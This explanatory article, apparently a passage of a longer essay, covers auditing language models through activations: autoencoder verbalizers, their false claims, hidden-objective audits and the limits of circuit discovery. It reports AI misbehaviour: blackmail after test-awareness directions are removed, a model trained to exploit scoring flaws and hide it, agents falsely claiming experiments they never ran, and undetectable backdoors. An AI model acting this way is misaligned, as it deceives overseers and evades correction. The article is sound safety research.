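Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten strongest directions at every point. In the most severe version, the model could answer almost no two-step questions, but it still judged the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

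This division is useful to an auditor if a dangerous plan requires the flexible reasoning that passes through J-space. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a scenario like the one above, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the prompt. After the researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The state they removed had been preventing some harmful behaviour, whether or not it was a belief.

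But Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring J-space is enough. A harmful habit might run outside it, as line-breaking does, if training has reinforced the habit often enough. The lens also works only from about a third of the way through the model, and it can identify only concepts that have a single token. A machine-only concept would show up as loosely related words, if at all. The researchers find some word lists they can't interpret, and they don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or content they failed to recognise.

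An autoencoder can write whole sentences, but they too consist of existing words. With a score of 0.7, the rebuilt activations lack 30 percent of the variation in the originals. The missing part could be noise or detail that doesn't fit into 500 tokens, or it could include distinctions that English doesn't express.

### Whether the descriptions are true

Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Paris" whenever the activations stood for London, and vice versa. If the reconstructor had learned the same swap, it would rebuild the activations perfectly, so the score would not reveal that every sentence about either city was wrong. Such a neat swap is unlikely because both parts learn from ordinary summaries in the first stage of training.

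Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for private codes by rewording the descriptions, reordering the passages and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so they found little sign of such codes. However, this check would miss the switched cities, because a French translation would keep the mistake.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this with an experiment. For each of 40 conversations, it compared the true account of an activation with eight accounts of other activations, and the true account won all 320 comparisons. A second test compared the true account with fluent versions of it that contained one, two or four false claims. The true account won only 56 to 64 percent of these comparisons, where guessing would win 50 percent.

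False claims are also common in practice. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in their descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the original text. For a text about a musician called Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. It captured the theme of a stage name followed by a real one, but all the names were wrong.

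The descriptions were still informative, since another language model that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Some unsupported claims, though not invented names, may also be correct, because they may describe a suspicion the model holds that doesn't appear in the text, which is what an auditor hopes to find.

It is unclear whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the rebuilding of activations improved. When they instead rewarded descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations, unsupported claims grew more slowly and most of the gain in information remained.

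Anthropic's researchers trust themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which are more often true. Researchers can also delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Deleting true claims worsens it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for single claims are noisy. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reverses a claim instead of deleting it, and describes cases where the reconstruction depended on a claim's wording even though the claim was false.

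A correct description also doesn't prove that the verbalizer read the target's activations, because the verbalizer is a full language model and can guess a lot from a few clues. According to *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), a model does just as well on some tasks from the target's input alone, without any activations. On those tasks, an auditor who already has the input learns nothing extra from the verbalizer.

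Better evidence comes from checks that don't depend on the description. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found activity they took to represent Texas. They replaced it with activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. If they had misread the first pattern, the swap would probably have failed. The training data behind the Russian answers was an even more independent check, because people could read it themselves.

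### Why asking the model is not enough

An auditor could instead ask the model how it reached an answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that it uses two paths at the same time. One estimates the total, and the other works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the total must be 95.

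When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The model was not necessarily lying, because it had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and had separately developed its own way of adding during training. Anthropic has made the same point about chains of thought.

An autoencoder would not fully solve this problem. It describes what the activations contain at one point, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show the algorithm that connects one point to the next. In one test, they gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. To confirm this,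 the researchers had to trace which earlier activity influenced the final answer, and they found that the model's own result had outweighed the calculator's.

### Audits of models with a planted objective

Researchers can test how well an audit works by hiding something in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented research paper, which listed 52 supposed flaws in the programs that score AI answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws and conceal that it was doing so.

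Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered its objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's parameters or training data, failed. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the task to AI agents, which succeeded in 13 percent of runs. The success rate rose to 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many runs.

Searching the training data had helped greatly in these audits, but an outside auditor may not have that data. Agents with an autoencoder could find the objective without the data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not seen agents do reliably with earlier tools. Typically, an agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known flaws in scoring programs. Agents with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features, found features for individual habits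 but not the idea that connected them.

Several details make this result less general than it sounds:

- The researchers had changed the marking rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They thought the old rules had undervalued it, but the change favours tools that supply such evidence.
- The layer mattered. An autoencoder for a later layer described some of the habits but never mentioned scoring programs.
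- The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own parameters already held traces of the invented paper. It might partly have been reporting what it knew instead of what it read.
- The model had learned its objective from documents that stated it in words. An objective that arose from rewards alone might be harder to put into words.

An auditor also needs to know how often the method would flag a model that has no problem, which an experiment on a single problematic model can't show.

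### Who checks the translator

Human oversight is hardest when a model is much more capable than any system people already trust. In the experiment with the planted objective, the investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was more capable than the target, an altered version of the much older Haiku 3.5. The less capable Haiku 4.5 did judge descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations, but only by comparing their claims with a text it could read, which is far easier than interpreting the activations.

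The verbalizer avoids a gap in ability because it is a copy of its target, but an auditor who distrusts the target must still decide whether to trust the copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the copy may be honest even if the target is not, since its reward depends on conveying everything in the activations. The altered Haiku 3.5 gives this some support. Anthropic had trained it to conceal its objective, but the descriptions from its copy pointed to the objective anyway. This one success doesn't show that the copy of a more capable model would be as honest. A separate, weaker reader would not share the target's tendencies, but it would have to learn to interpret unfamiliar activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports an attempt to have one model read another's activations and concludes that the approach needs more work. Training a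 model against either kind of reader can also make the reader less reliable.

Adding more AI checkers doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on AI agents that do interpretability research, describes agents that claimed to have removed parts of a model and measured the effect, although their code showed they hadn't. The speaker argued that people will need automated evaluators to catch such false claims, but that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate those evaluators.

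The chain of checkers has to end in something people can confirm themselves, such as a faulty training file or a planted secret they already know. People can also check samples. Two of Anthropic's researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on 97 percent of them, though this showed only that the judge read the descriptions as they did, not that the descriptions were true. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026) proposes a stricter standard for explanations. In its example, a family doctor receives a prediction from an AI system, and a good explanation should help the doctor notice when the prediction is wrong. A fluent explanation that makes right and wrong predictions look equally convincing fails this standard.

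### Limits on any auditor

Some limits would apply even to an auditor with perfect tools for reading activations. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, meaning a set of the network's components that can do a particular task by itself. The smallest such set would give the simplest explanation. But a network with 300 components has 2³⁰⁰ possible circuits, far more than the atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can try them all.

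*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that many versions of this search have no efficient method that always works, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. For many versions, even getting close to the best answer is hard. These results hold however intelligent the solver is, so a more capable AI auditor would face the same barrier.

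They also showed that some less ambitious searches are easy. For example, an auditor could switch off one part after another until the network can no longer do the task, then restore the last part. The remaining circuit can do the task, and the auditor knows at least one part that it needs. With 300 parts, this takes at most 300 tests. The circuit may be much larger than necessary, but it may still be small enough to study.

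The proofs also cover every possible network, including contrived ones that training would never produce. Heule and colleagues worked on a problem of colouring whole numbers, from a family of problems that is just as hard in general, yet their computers settled the case of 7,825 numbers. Trained networks may likewise have enough structure for imperfect methods to work well. An auditor also seldom needs the smallest circuit to find out whether a model recognises a test.

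Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has similarly stopped hoping for a complete account of how models work. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said that detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would be useful if other techniques helped fill the gaps. This target is sensible when the missing concepts resemble the rest, but it offers less protection if somebody has chosen what to hide. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, a dishonest developer can give a model a secret trigger that no efficient test of its answers will find. An auditor who suspects this has to examine how the developer trained the model.
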